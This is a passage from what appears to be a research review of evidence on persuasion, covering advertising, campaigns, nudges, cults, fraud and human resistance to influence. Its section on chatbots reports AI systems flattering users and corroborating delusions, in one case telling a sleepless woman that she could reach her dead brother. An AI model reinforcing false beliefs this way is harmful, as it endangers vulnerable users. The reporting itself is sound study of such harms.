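| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method made the advertisements look nearly five times as effective at producing purchases as they were. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, attribute the error more to missing data than to weak models. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space to show somebody an advertisement, and it doesn't keep all the data that determined the winner. Claims about the power of advertising that rest on ordinary campaign records therefore warrant considerable scepticism.

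### What companies get for their money

In 2012 eBay tested its search advertising by switching some of it off. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that advertisements shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the ordinary search result instead. On other searches, the advertisements increased purchases by people who were new to eBay or seldom used it. But most of the money went on regular customers, who would have come anyway, so the average return was negative.

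Shapiro and colleagues studied television advertising for 288 brands of packaged goods. Advertisers buy most television time in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week in which an advertisement runs in a given city is partly accidental. The researchers used this variation, rather than an experiment, to estimate that a 1% increase in advertising raised the median brand's sales by 0.014%. At that rate, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%, whereas earlier reviews of published studies had implied more than 10%.

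Shapiro and colleagues found that for over 80% of the brands they studied, an extra week of advertising cost more than it earned. The whole schedule was better than no advertising for only a third of the brands. They suggest that companies may overspend because some managers fear for their careers if advertising turns out to be useless, while others trust published studies, even though disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

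These estimates mostly cover familiar brands and follow each advertisement's effect for a year, so they don't show what a brand would lose if it stopped advertising for decades. Lewis and Rao also warn that their results may not hold for small firms or new products. Advertising probably has more effect when it tells people something they didn't know, as it did with eBay's new customers.

### Election campaigns

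By the end of a general election campaign, most voters have already decided how to vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and adds nine new ones run with the canvassing organisation Working America. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months changed votes by 0.13 percentage points on average, or about one voter in 800. The confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true effect may be zero. The new experiments also averaged about zero.

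Contact earlier in the campaign seemed to work better, moving votes by about two points when researchers surveyed people straight away, but the effect had faded in the two studies that checked again later. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters eventually hear both sides' arguments from the news and fall back on their party. Consistent with this, the average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures, which carry no party label.

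Campaigns can also win more votes by testing which groups respond to persuasion. Working America ran experiments early in 2016 to identify the groups that responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman, who advised the organisation without pay. The method didn't work everywhere, because some elections had no such groups.

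Better advertisements might not help political campaigns much. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 professionally made advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from noise. The effects hardly depended on whether the advertisement attacked or praised, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. The participants in these experiments had agreed to watch, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect when they randomly chose which areas would get a set of digital advertisements and measured real votes.

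Coppock and his co-authors also worked out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results from 2016, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired. Readers might then have built theories to explain the difference.

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, some users left the platforms for six weeks, which barely changed their polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In another, published in 2025, removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge,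 turnout, donations or views of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the parties' own supporters, often to ask for money, so there may have been little persuasion to remove.

A trial on X, formerly Twitter, found more of an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a chronological feed or one chosen by the platform's algorithm. Over seven weeks, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's views in a conservative direction on several current issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump, but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Experiments that remove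 a source of influence for a few weeks, like those in 2020, may therefore underestimate the effect it had when people first encountered it.

### Matching the message to the person

A model can guess somebody's personality from their Facebook Likes with moderate accuracy. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Likes to target extraverts and introverts with advertisements for beauty products in either a lively or a quiet style. People who saw the style that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy.

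The campaign reached about 3.1 million people, and 390 of them, or one in 8,000, bought something, so a 50% improvement means roughly five more purchases per 100,000 people. A retailer might welcome the extra sales, but hardly anyone in either group changed what they did.

Even the 50% is in doubt because, as Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out, Facebook didn't assign the advertisements at random. For each advertisement, its system learns which users are likely to respond and shows the advertisement to more people like them. The extraverts who saw the lively version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's system could not explain why each style did better with its intended audience. Gordon and his colleagues later failed to remove the same selection problem by statistical means in *Close Enough?*. Settling the matter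 would take a properly randomised comparison.

In politics, knowing more about people seems to add little to persuasion. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested many messages on a sample, then used machine learning to choose the best one for each new person. For messages on a given policy, this was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives they tried, though mainly on one of the two issues. Choosing messages by several personal characteristics was no more persuasive than choosing by one.

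The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became famous for claiming it could influence voters by targeting them according to personality. It obtained and misused data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, by Facebook's estimate, and worked for Ted Cruz and then Trump before the 2016 election. Nobody has measured its effect with an experiment, and the main evidence for its influence is still its own sales pitch. Britain's data regulator, which seized the company's files, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard, that its models were probably much less accurate on new people than on those used to build them, and that some of its own staff doubted them. Trump's digital director said he hadn't used the personality profiles because he didn't think they worked, although he had an interest in claiming the credit himself.

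Averages can hide effects on particular groups. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied two million voters during an $8.9 million digital campaign against Trump in 2020 and found almost no effect on overall turnout. But turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that researchers who report only averages overlook such differences, and that messages meant to discourage particular groups from voting probably worked. This is likely, since discouraging someone who is unsure about voting is easier than changing whom they support.

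### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Examples are a reminder, a simpler form, or a letter telling people that most of their neighbours have paid their taxes.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 SD, which would make nudges far stronger than almost any campaign. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the average would be 0.04 SD if failed studies were as easy to publish as successful ones.

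A correction that large is possible because small studies reach statistical significance only when they measure a large effect. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.04 SD, and many teams test it on 100 people per group. A result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.28 SD, so if only significant results are published, every published estimate will be at least seven times the true effect. These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and 0.04 is an average over very different nudges, some of which may work well.

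*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided publication bias by collecting every trial that two of the largest American "nudge units" had run for governments, published or not. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up, such as the share of people who got a vaccination or applied for a benefit, by 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

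Defaults, which determine what happens to people who do nothing, are the exception because their effects are large. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before it. A review of 58 studies by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though it too relies mainly on published studies, which may inflate the estimate.

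Most attempts to influence people work only if those people notice a message, believe it, remember it and then act, and some drop out at each stage. Inattention and procrastination make a default more effective, because it applies to anyone who does nothing. Some people also take the default as a recommendation, and giving up something they already have can feel like a loss.

Defaults are weaker when people know what they want. Bronchetti and colleagues (2013) found that putting part of low-income Americans' tax refunds into savings bonds by default had no effect on how many saved, apparently because many had already planned how to spend the money. Defaults also do not always achieve their purpose. Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, because people change jobs and withdraw their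 savings. Defaults are good at changing what happens to people who have no firm view, but there is little sign that they change what those people believe.

### Small averages and the ceiling

These averages don't set an upper limit on influence. They describe what professionals achieved with short films, letters and reminders, often among people who had already made up their minds. Campaign experiments also measure the effect of adding one message when voters are already hearing from everybody else, so they can't show what would happen if one side controlled most of what voters heard. None of these messages could reply to people as a chatbot can, and chatbots have already been more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments.

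The gap between the best and the average attempt is a better guide to how much better design could achieve. In the 2016 experiments, the differences between advertisements were no larger than chance could explain, which suggests that a much cleverer thirty-second film would not have done much better. Milkman and colleagues (2021) found larger differences among 54 programmes that 30 scientists designed to get members of a gym chain to exercise more. Just under half of the programmes worked, raising weekly visits by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave small rewards for coming back after a missed session. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, and outside judges failed to predict which would do best. Someone able to predict this could have chosen the 27% programme from the start, but people designed every programme, so the study can't show what a different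 kind of designer would have thought of.

An average also doesn't show how much an effect varies between people. A rise of 1.4 percentage points in take-up may mean that a letter changed what 14 people in every 1,000 did and had no effect on the other 986. If somebody could identify the 14 beforehand, as Working America partly did with voters, the letter's influence on them would look strong.

Small effects can be valuable when they reach many people. If a government sends ten million people a reworded letter that raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, 140,000 more people act. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a news report on the 2016 experiments, Coppock said that effects as small as theirs could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At one voter gained for every 800 contacted, a campaign could have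 gained that many by contacting about 430,000 people. Its opponent could have done the same, roughly cancelling the gain, unless one side had far more money or a much cheaper way of reaching people.

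## Do cults and "brainwashing" show that minds can be taken over?

If anything can change almost anyone's mind, we are likely to find it in long confinement or closed groups. A prison or religious commune can take up all of a person's attention for years, while an advertisement gets half a minute of it.

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" around 1950 as a translation of the Chinese colloquial term *hsi nao*, "wash brain". The Korean War (1950–53) made the idea famous. Captured American airmen signed false confessions to germ warfare, and when the fighting ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home. Many Americans concluded that China had found a way to control minds.

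### Thought reform

Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, rejected that conclusion but thought there was something real behind it. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, spent 17 months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through the Communist programme of "thought reform". He saw most of the Westerners within days or weeks of their release, usually for 15 to 20 hours each, and visited many of them again three or four years later. For a Western prisoner, the process went roughly like this:

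1. The police arrested him for espionage, usually on flimsy or invented evidence, and held him for between one and five years, with no trial until just before his release.
2. Interrogators demanded a confession. Cellmates who had already confessed denounced him, and in the harshest cases guards chained him and kept him awake for days.
3. When he began to confess, his treatment improved, but he had to keep revising his story until it satisfied them.
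4. He then spent months or years in group study, where the prisoners criticised their own and one another's thoughts from a Communist standpoint.

The process was very good at producing confessions but much less effective at converting people to Communism. Lifton describes two of the Westerners as "apparent converts". One of them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, still held his new views three and a half years after his release, although none of his colleagues shared them. He told Lifton, "If Moscow stands for de Gaulle, then I am for de Gaulle." Lifton thought Simon's conversion was as impressive a result as any he saw. But Simon had already thrown himself into Catholicism, then America, then China, and Lifton believed that an all-or-nothing temperament and a strong tendency to feel guilty had made both converts susceptible.

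Thought reform could also damage people without converting them. One priest, who gave lectures against it, admitted that for months after his release, whenever he saw a staircase, he thought it would be a good place to jump from.

Lifton's sample provides little evidence of how well the programme worked on the Chinese population, its main target. His Chinese subjects had left the country, often because they had reacted badly to the programme, and people it had lastingly persuaded would probably have stayed.

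The psychologist Edgar Schein studied American prisoners, both soldiers and civilians. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he found no sign of the popular theory that the Chinese had used Ivan Pavlov's research on conditioning dogs. According to Global Dashboard, the captors in Korea worked in small steps. They got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to sign a list of them, then to read the list to a group or on the radio. Schein found that most prisoners collaborated at some point in ways that seemed trivial to them. Some crossed their fingers while they confessed in public. Several thousand prisoners went home when they could, and the 21 who stayed were well under 1% of the total.

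An anonymous reviewer in the CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* concluded that Russian and Chinese methods grew out of police practice and political need, and that neither government understood them better than Western scientists did. The reviewer thought the setting made it very hard for prisoners not to produce a confession, but that how far they gave way against their will was still in dispute.

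The CIA nevertheless looked for a scientific method of brainwashing. Its MKUltra programme, which began in 1953, gave people LSD and other drugs, in some cases without their knowledge, and funded research on hypnosis, electric shocks and sensory deprivation. The aims included a truth drug and a way to make people act against their will. The agency destroyed most of the files in 1973, but those that survive describe no reliable way to achieve either.

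### The Moonies, counted from different starting points

In the 1970s the fear of brainwashing shifted to new religious movements, especially the Unification Church. Outsiders called its members Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Parents saw their children give up university and jobs after a weekend retreat, and some paid "deprogrammers" to seize them and argue them out of their new beliefs.

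The sociologist Eileen Barker spent years studying the Unification Church in Britain for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker (2011) recalled insisting on independent funding, and on a full list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. Workshop hosts never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments.

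The Spectator's 1984 review of *The Making of a Moonie* reported that these methods "work a bit, but not very well". Of people who went to a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Wikipedia's article on the book puts the share who joined for more than a week at under 25%, so summaries of the book disagree on that figure. According to the same article, fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a centre were still in the movement after two years. If 40 of every 1,000 workshop guests stayed, that implies at least 8,000 (40 × 200) centre visitors for every 1,000 workshop guests.

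| Stage | People | Share who were full-time members two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | 8,000 or more | 0.5% or less |
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | 4% |
| Joined for more than a week | about 100 | about 40% |
| Full-time member two years later | 40 | 100% |

Whether recruitment looks weak or strong depends on which group the 40 people are counted against. The church persuaded fewer than 1% of those who visited its centre to give up an ordinary life, but 4% of those who attended a workshop. The church's opponents pointed out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, and those people went home to their families and jobs afterwards. The 4% is also far higher than the success rate of election campaigns, which may win one voter in 800.

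None of these percentages measures the workshop's effect, though, because some guests might have joined without it. Similarly, some people shown an advertisement aimed at likely buyers would have bought the product anyway. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists 1,621 workshop applicants among the people Barker surveyed, but nobody turned away a random half of such applicants to see how many fewer would join.

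An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed guests through a church's 21-day sequence of workshops. Of these guests, 71% dropped out after two days and 9% eventually joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than people who dropped out late. Some were already fairly isolated when they arrived, so the church didn't need to isolate them.

### Getting people in and keeping them in

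Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had examined prisoners returning from the Korean War, became the best-known advocate of the view that cults overpower their recruits. In the 1980s she led an American Psychological Association task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control" (DIMPAC). In May 1987 the association's board on social responsibility refused to accept the task force's report, judging that it lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness. The board also said it had too little information to take a position on the issue itself, so both sides have since claimed that the decision supports them.

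Singer's main critics, Dick Anthony, Thomas Robbins and James Richardson, argued that Lifton and Schein had not found what she cited them for. Chinese captors could imprison and punish people and still converted few of them, while Singer claimed that cults had a deeper effect on people who were free to leave. The critics also pointed out that many members did leave. Singer replied that a group doesn't need to lock people in if it deceives newcomers about what they are joining and then controls their sleep, who they spend time with and what they hear.

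In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the narrower claim that brainwashing is a poor explanation of why people join cults but a better one of why they stay, because it makes leaving harder. A member compares life inside with life outside, taking into account what she would lose by leaving. After ten years, she may have given the group her savings, married inside it, lost touch with old friends and come to believe that leaving means damnation. She might stay even if she no longer enjoys it and would never join today.

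On this view, the 99.5% who never joined are irrelevant. The figures for those who did join still matter, because about 60 of the 100 who joined for more than a week had left within two years. That is roughly 4% a month, too high a rate for a group that traps its members. Zablocki could answer that leaving takes longer than two years to become hard. A better test would compare leaving rates among ten-year members with those among long-serving monks, because much of what makes leaving hard, such as having no savings or outside friends, arises in any all-absorbing life. To call it brainwashing, one also has to show that the group changed members' minds in order to make leaving harder.

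The experiences of the former prisoners Lifton studied give Zablocki some support. Nearly all grieved after their release. Most missed China, but some missed the closeness of the cell group that had denounced them.

### Fraud looks for the susceptible

Romance and investment fraud cause some of the largest changes in behaviour that strangers achieve with words alone. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received about 48,000 reports of investment fraud, with average losses of nearly $140,000. Criminals often spend weeks or months building a friendship or courtship before asking for money, and they may let the victim withdraw a small "profit" to build trust.

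Fraudsters find their victims by contacting huge numbers of people and dropping those who hesitate, so such cases are weaker evidence of near-total control than they seem. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that this is why so many email swindlers claim to be Nigerian princes. Sending the emails takes little effort, but talking to those who answer takes time, and a ridiculous story drives away sceptics who would use up that time and never pay.

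Suppose a million people get an email, each reply costs a swindler $20 in time, and each victim pays $2,000. A believable story draws 10,000 replies and 80 victims, so it brings in $160,000 but costs $200,000. An absurd story draws 500 replies and 50 victims, so it brings in $100,000 and costs $10,000. The absurd story is more profitable, although it fails with 19,999 out of every 20,000 people.

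If software cut the cost of each conversation to $1, the believable story would make $150,000 and the absurd one $99,500. Cheaper conversations therefore make it profitable to try to fool more people, even if nobody becomes easier to fool.

### Delusions and long chatbot use

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with AI chatbots. Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users (known as sycophancy), which could reinforce a false belief that friends would challenge.

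*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed cases. A 26-year-old American medical professional, who understood how language models work and had never had psychosis, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had not slept for 36 hours. She asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. When she pressed it during another sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could talk to her brother.

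She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she relapsed after stopping that medication, resuming the stimulant and again sleeping too little, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues think the relapse suggests that the chatbot's role may have been partly coincidental, but they concluded from the first set of logs that it had helped to form the delusion. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions against medical advice. They judged the chatbot to be one of several factors and not the main cause.

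The best count so far comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at one American medical centre for mentions of AI, and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms that were already present or emerging. It seemed to bring on psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three cases. A similar search in Denmark, reported in Aarhus University's *New research*, found apparent harm, including delusions and suicidal thoughts, in 38 of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Both counts are probably too low, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots or write down the answers.

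OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the share of users at about 560,000 people a week, out of roughly 800 million. Bergson and colleagues say their own figure converges with OpenAI's estimates, but theirs is a share of patients, so the resemblance means little. OpenAI's estimate also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if it harmed nobody.

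Seventeen of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. This may be because people are most vulnerable when psychosis is beginning, or because doctors look harder for a trigger in a first episode.

Heavy chatbot use and vulnerability to psychosis go together. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those with more early signs of psychosis were no more likely to have tried a chatbot, but among chatbot users, 22% of this group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. A single survey can't show whether heavy use contributes to the symptoms or results from them.

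In the worst cases, users have far more contact with chatbots than participants do in any persuasion experiment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from the logs of 19 affected users, an average of more than 20,000 each. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to current chatbots, which still produced the kinds of reply associated with delusional spirals. This test did not measure how much the replies change users. The evidence supports the view that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, since the logs show a plausible mechanism, but how often they cause psychosis that would not otherwise have happened is unknown.

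### What isolation, dependence and time add

A person in a prison cell or a commune hears no one who disagrees with the persuaders, and depends on them for food, company or approval. Over months, the persuaders can ask for one small concession after another. This mostly produces compliance, which tends to fade after the person leaves, and sometimes lasting belief in people already inclined towards it.

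This kind of influence also takes a lot of labor. Chinese prisons needed guards, interrogators and cellmates for each prisoner, and the Unification Church needed hosts who never left a guest's side. The Communist Party could extend thought reform to a whole population because it controlled the universities, workplaces and newspapers.

A chatbot removes most of the human effort, since it can talk to millions of people all night. But it doesn't control users' food or movements, and they can close the chat, so the isolation has to come from their own lives. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks, some of whom sleep badly and withdraw from other people while this happens.

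If chatbots caused or worsened delusions in only one in 100,000 of 800 million users, 8,000 people would be affected. Taking over a mind would also require the persuader to choose the belief. The woman who thought she could reach her dead brother already had that hope when she started the conversation.

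## How well do people resist persuasion, and do they adapt to new forms of it?

Most people who visited a Unification Church centre never joined, and most people who see a campaign advertisement vote as they would have anyway. They may resist because they notice weak reasons and untrustworthy speakers, or because they aren't paying attention. The explanation affects how much influence is possible, because a more capable persuader could probably get people's attention, but someone who checks what she hears would still want a good reason, or a convincing imitation of one.

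### Why listeners need defences

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people would stop listening to one another if speakers could deceive them freely. Speakers want to influence their audience, and lying is sometimes the best way to do it. Suppose an honest tip from a stranger earns the listener £10 and a lie loses her £30. If half of all tips are lies, a listener who believes them all loses £10 per tip on average. She would do better to ignore them all, and then liars would gain nothing either. But if she can reject 80% of the lies while accepting 90% of the honest tips, she gains an average of £1.50 per tip. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can sort messages well enough to make listening worthwhile. They call the mental habits involved epistemic vigilance.

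People judge whether a speaker knows the subject and means well. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who seem kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest person to give false information. Listeners also compare what they hear with what they already believe. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that he is a doctor, because medical training takes years.

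Arguments let a speaker convince someone who won't take her word for it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy says Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and he can judge what they suggest without relying on Barbara's opinion.

These checks have weak points. People judge whether a face looks trustworthy within a tenth of a second, and more time barely changes their judgment. They can test a claim only against the few beliefs that come to mind, and those beliefs may be wrong. Sperber and colleagues surveyed the research to propose a theory, and they didn't measure how often the checks succeed.

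### Mercier's case and the Nazi evidence

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, goes further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and more likely to reject a sound message, such as the case for vaccination, than to accept a false one. In his view, false beliefs often spread because they fit people's intuitions, as a flat earth does, or because people profess them without acting on them. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* describes the rumour that a child sex ring was operating from the basement of a Washington pizzeria, which millions of people passed on, though only one stormed the restaurant with a rifle.

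Mercier treats Nazi propaganda, the obvious counterexample, as evidence that people resist persuasion. In strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, he says that even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda was "surprisingly ineffective at changing people's minds". He draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who concluded in the 1980s that Nazi propaganda worked mainly where it built on existing beliefs and did badly where it went against them, as in its attacks on the churches.

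Hitler's own speeches also seem to have won few votes. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, studied his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million people. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he didn't. They found that the speeches had a negligible effect except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a very short, intense and one-sided campaign. This method can't detect any effect the speeches had through newspaper coverage across the whole country, because that would have raised the vote in both kinds of place.

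*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in places with strong and weak radio signals. From 1929 the government allowed only political news favorable to it and kept the Nazis off the air, which lowered the party's vote share by an estimated 4.1 percentage points in the 1930 election. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same stations broadcast for him. Five weeks of this added about 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in March, or one voter in 35. By comparison, American campaigns that contact voters late in an election win over perhaps one in 800.

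The radio study partly supports Mercier as well. Later broadcasts increased deportations of Jews, which then resulted mostly from denunciations by ordinary Germans. But the increase came in areas with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether there had been pogroms during the Black Death. In places with little such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. Mercier takes this to mean that propaganda moved only people who already agreed with it. Adena and colleagues conclude that it did persuade people, provided most listeners didn't disagree beforehand. Both the runoff and the radio broadcasts of 1933 were one-sided, which suggests that resistance depends partly on hearing the other side.

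Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* makes a different objection. It argues that people did not evolve to deal with mass media, so the failure of mass propaganda is weak evidence of how well they resist deception by someone they are talking to. The objection has some force for chatbots, which reply to one person at a time.

### Where vigilance fails

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, a view he calls truth-default theory. In experiments, people do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo covered more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Sperber and colleagues add that even trained people do badly, and that children as young as three can fool adults with their lies.

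Levine thinks it is sensible to believe people by default because most people seldom lie. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 Americans by Levine and colleagues, 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, and 5% told nearly half of the lies. If one statement in 20 is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time, while someone who judges statements as accurately as people do in the laboratory would be right only 60% of the time.

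Mercier argues that people judge a speaker by considering whether the speaker has their interests at heart and whether they could hold the speaker to account later, rather than by relying on the speaker's manner to spot lies. Levine's research gives this some support. When he and his colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie, most described other people's reports, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Someone deceived into sending money may therefore find out only after sending it.

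People also rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even if it is false. Psychologists first reported this "illusory truth effect" in 1977. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found it even for claims that participants knew were false, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. But Pennycook and colleagues (2018) found no such effect for absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square.

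In a similar study, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert showed people invented statements about the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Distracted participants tended to remember the false statements as true, which he took as a sign that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants didn't care what a monishna is, so they had no reason to doubt the statements. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. This reply probably applies to the sari example too, but it is less reassuring about politics, since many voters have little personal stake in the details of a policy.

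Vigilance helps least when the deceiver already has the listener's trust. Bernard Madoff ran an investment fraud for decades before it collapsed in 2008, and many of his clients came through friends and charities that vouched for him. They had checked the source, as the theory recommends, and regulators had examined the firm without finding the fraud. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a stranger who handed him a convincing business card and said he was a doctor who had lost his wallet.

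Suspicion also has drawbacks. According to Harkness's (2020) review of Mercier's book, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi found that the most trusting people were the best judges of whom to trust. This may be because people who never trust strangers don't find out which ones would have kept their word. Some groups keep out anyone who disagrees, which removes the chance to learn. According to Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, members of these groups can then drop their usual caution, much as some cult members do.

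### Learning to recognise a sales pitch

In their persuasion knowledge model, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. A compliment from a shop assistant on commission, for instance, counts for less than the same compliment from a friend. Friestad and Wright expected this knowledge to change from one generation to the next, as persuaders change their methods and people talk about them.

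Banner advertisements are the usual example of people adapting to a new form of persuasion. AT&T's 1994 banner on the website HotWired was one of the first, and a reported 44% of the people who saw it clicked on it. Typical rates today are well below 1%. Learning may explain part of the fall, since researchers had found by 1998 that people searching a website often overlooked information in a banner. But the fall may also have other causes, because early web users were enthusiasts, the first banners were a novelty, and pages now carry far more of them. Click rates also measure curiosity rather than changes in belief.

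In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe an experiment they ran at Google. They randomly assigned users to see more or fewer search advertisements, or better or worse ones, over a long period, and then showed every group the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. People who had seen worse advertisements now clicked less, and people who had seen better ones clicked more. Google later halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches. The experiment shows that people learn which messages deserve attention, but it doesn't show that they get better at resisting a message they have read.

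Laws tend to follow new media slowly. American radio broadcasting began in 1920, but it was 1960 before Congress acted against disc jockeys who took secret payments for playing records. Cigarette commercials remained on American television until January 1971. Trends in advertising can't show how much such rules help people resist persuasion, because the audience, the messages and the law all change at the same time.

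### Can people be inoculated?

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire tried to protect people against persuasion the way a vaccine protects them against disease. He showed them a weak attack on a belief, with a rebuttal, before a stronger attack. In a review of 54 comparisons, Banas and Rains (2010) found that people inoculated this way resisted persuasion more than untreated people, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

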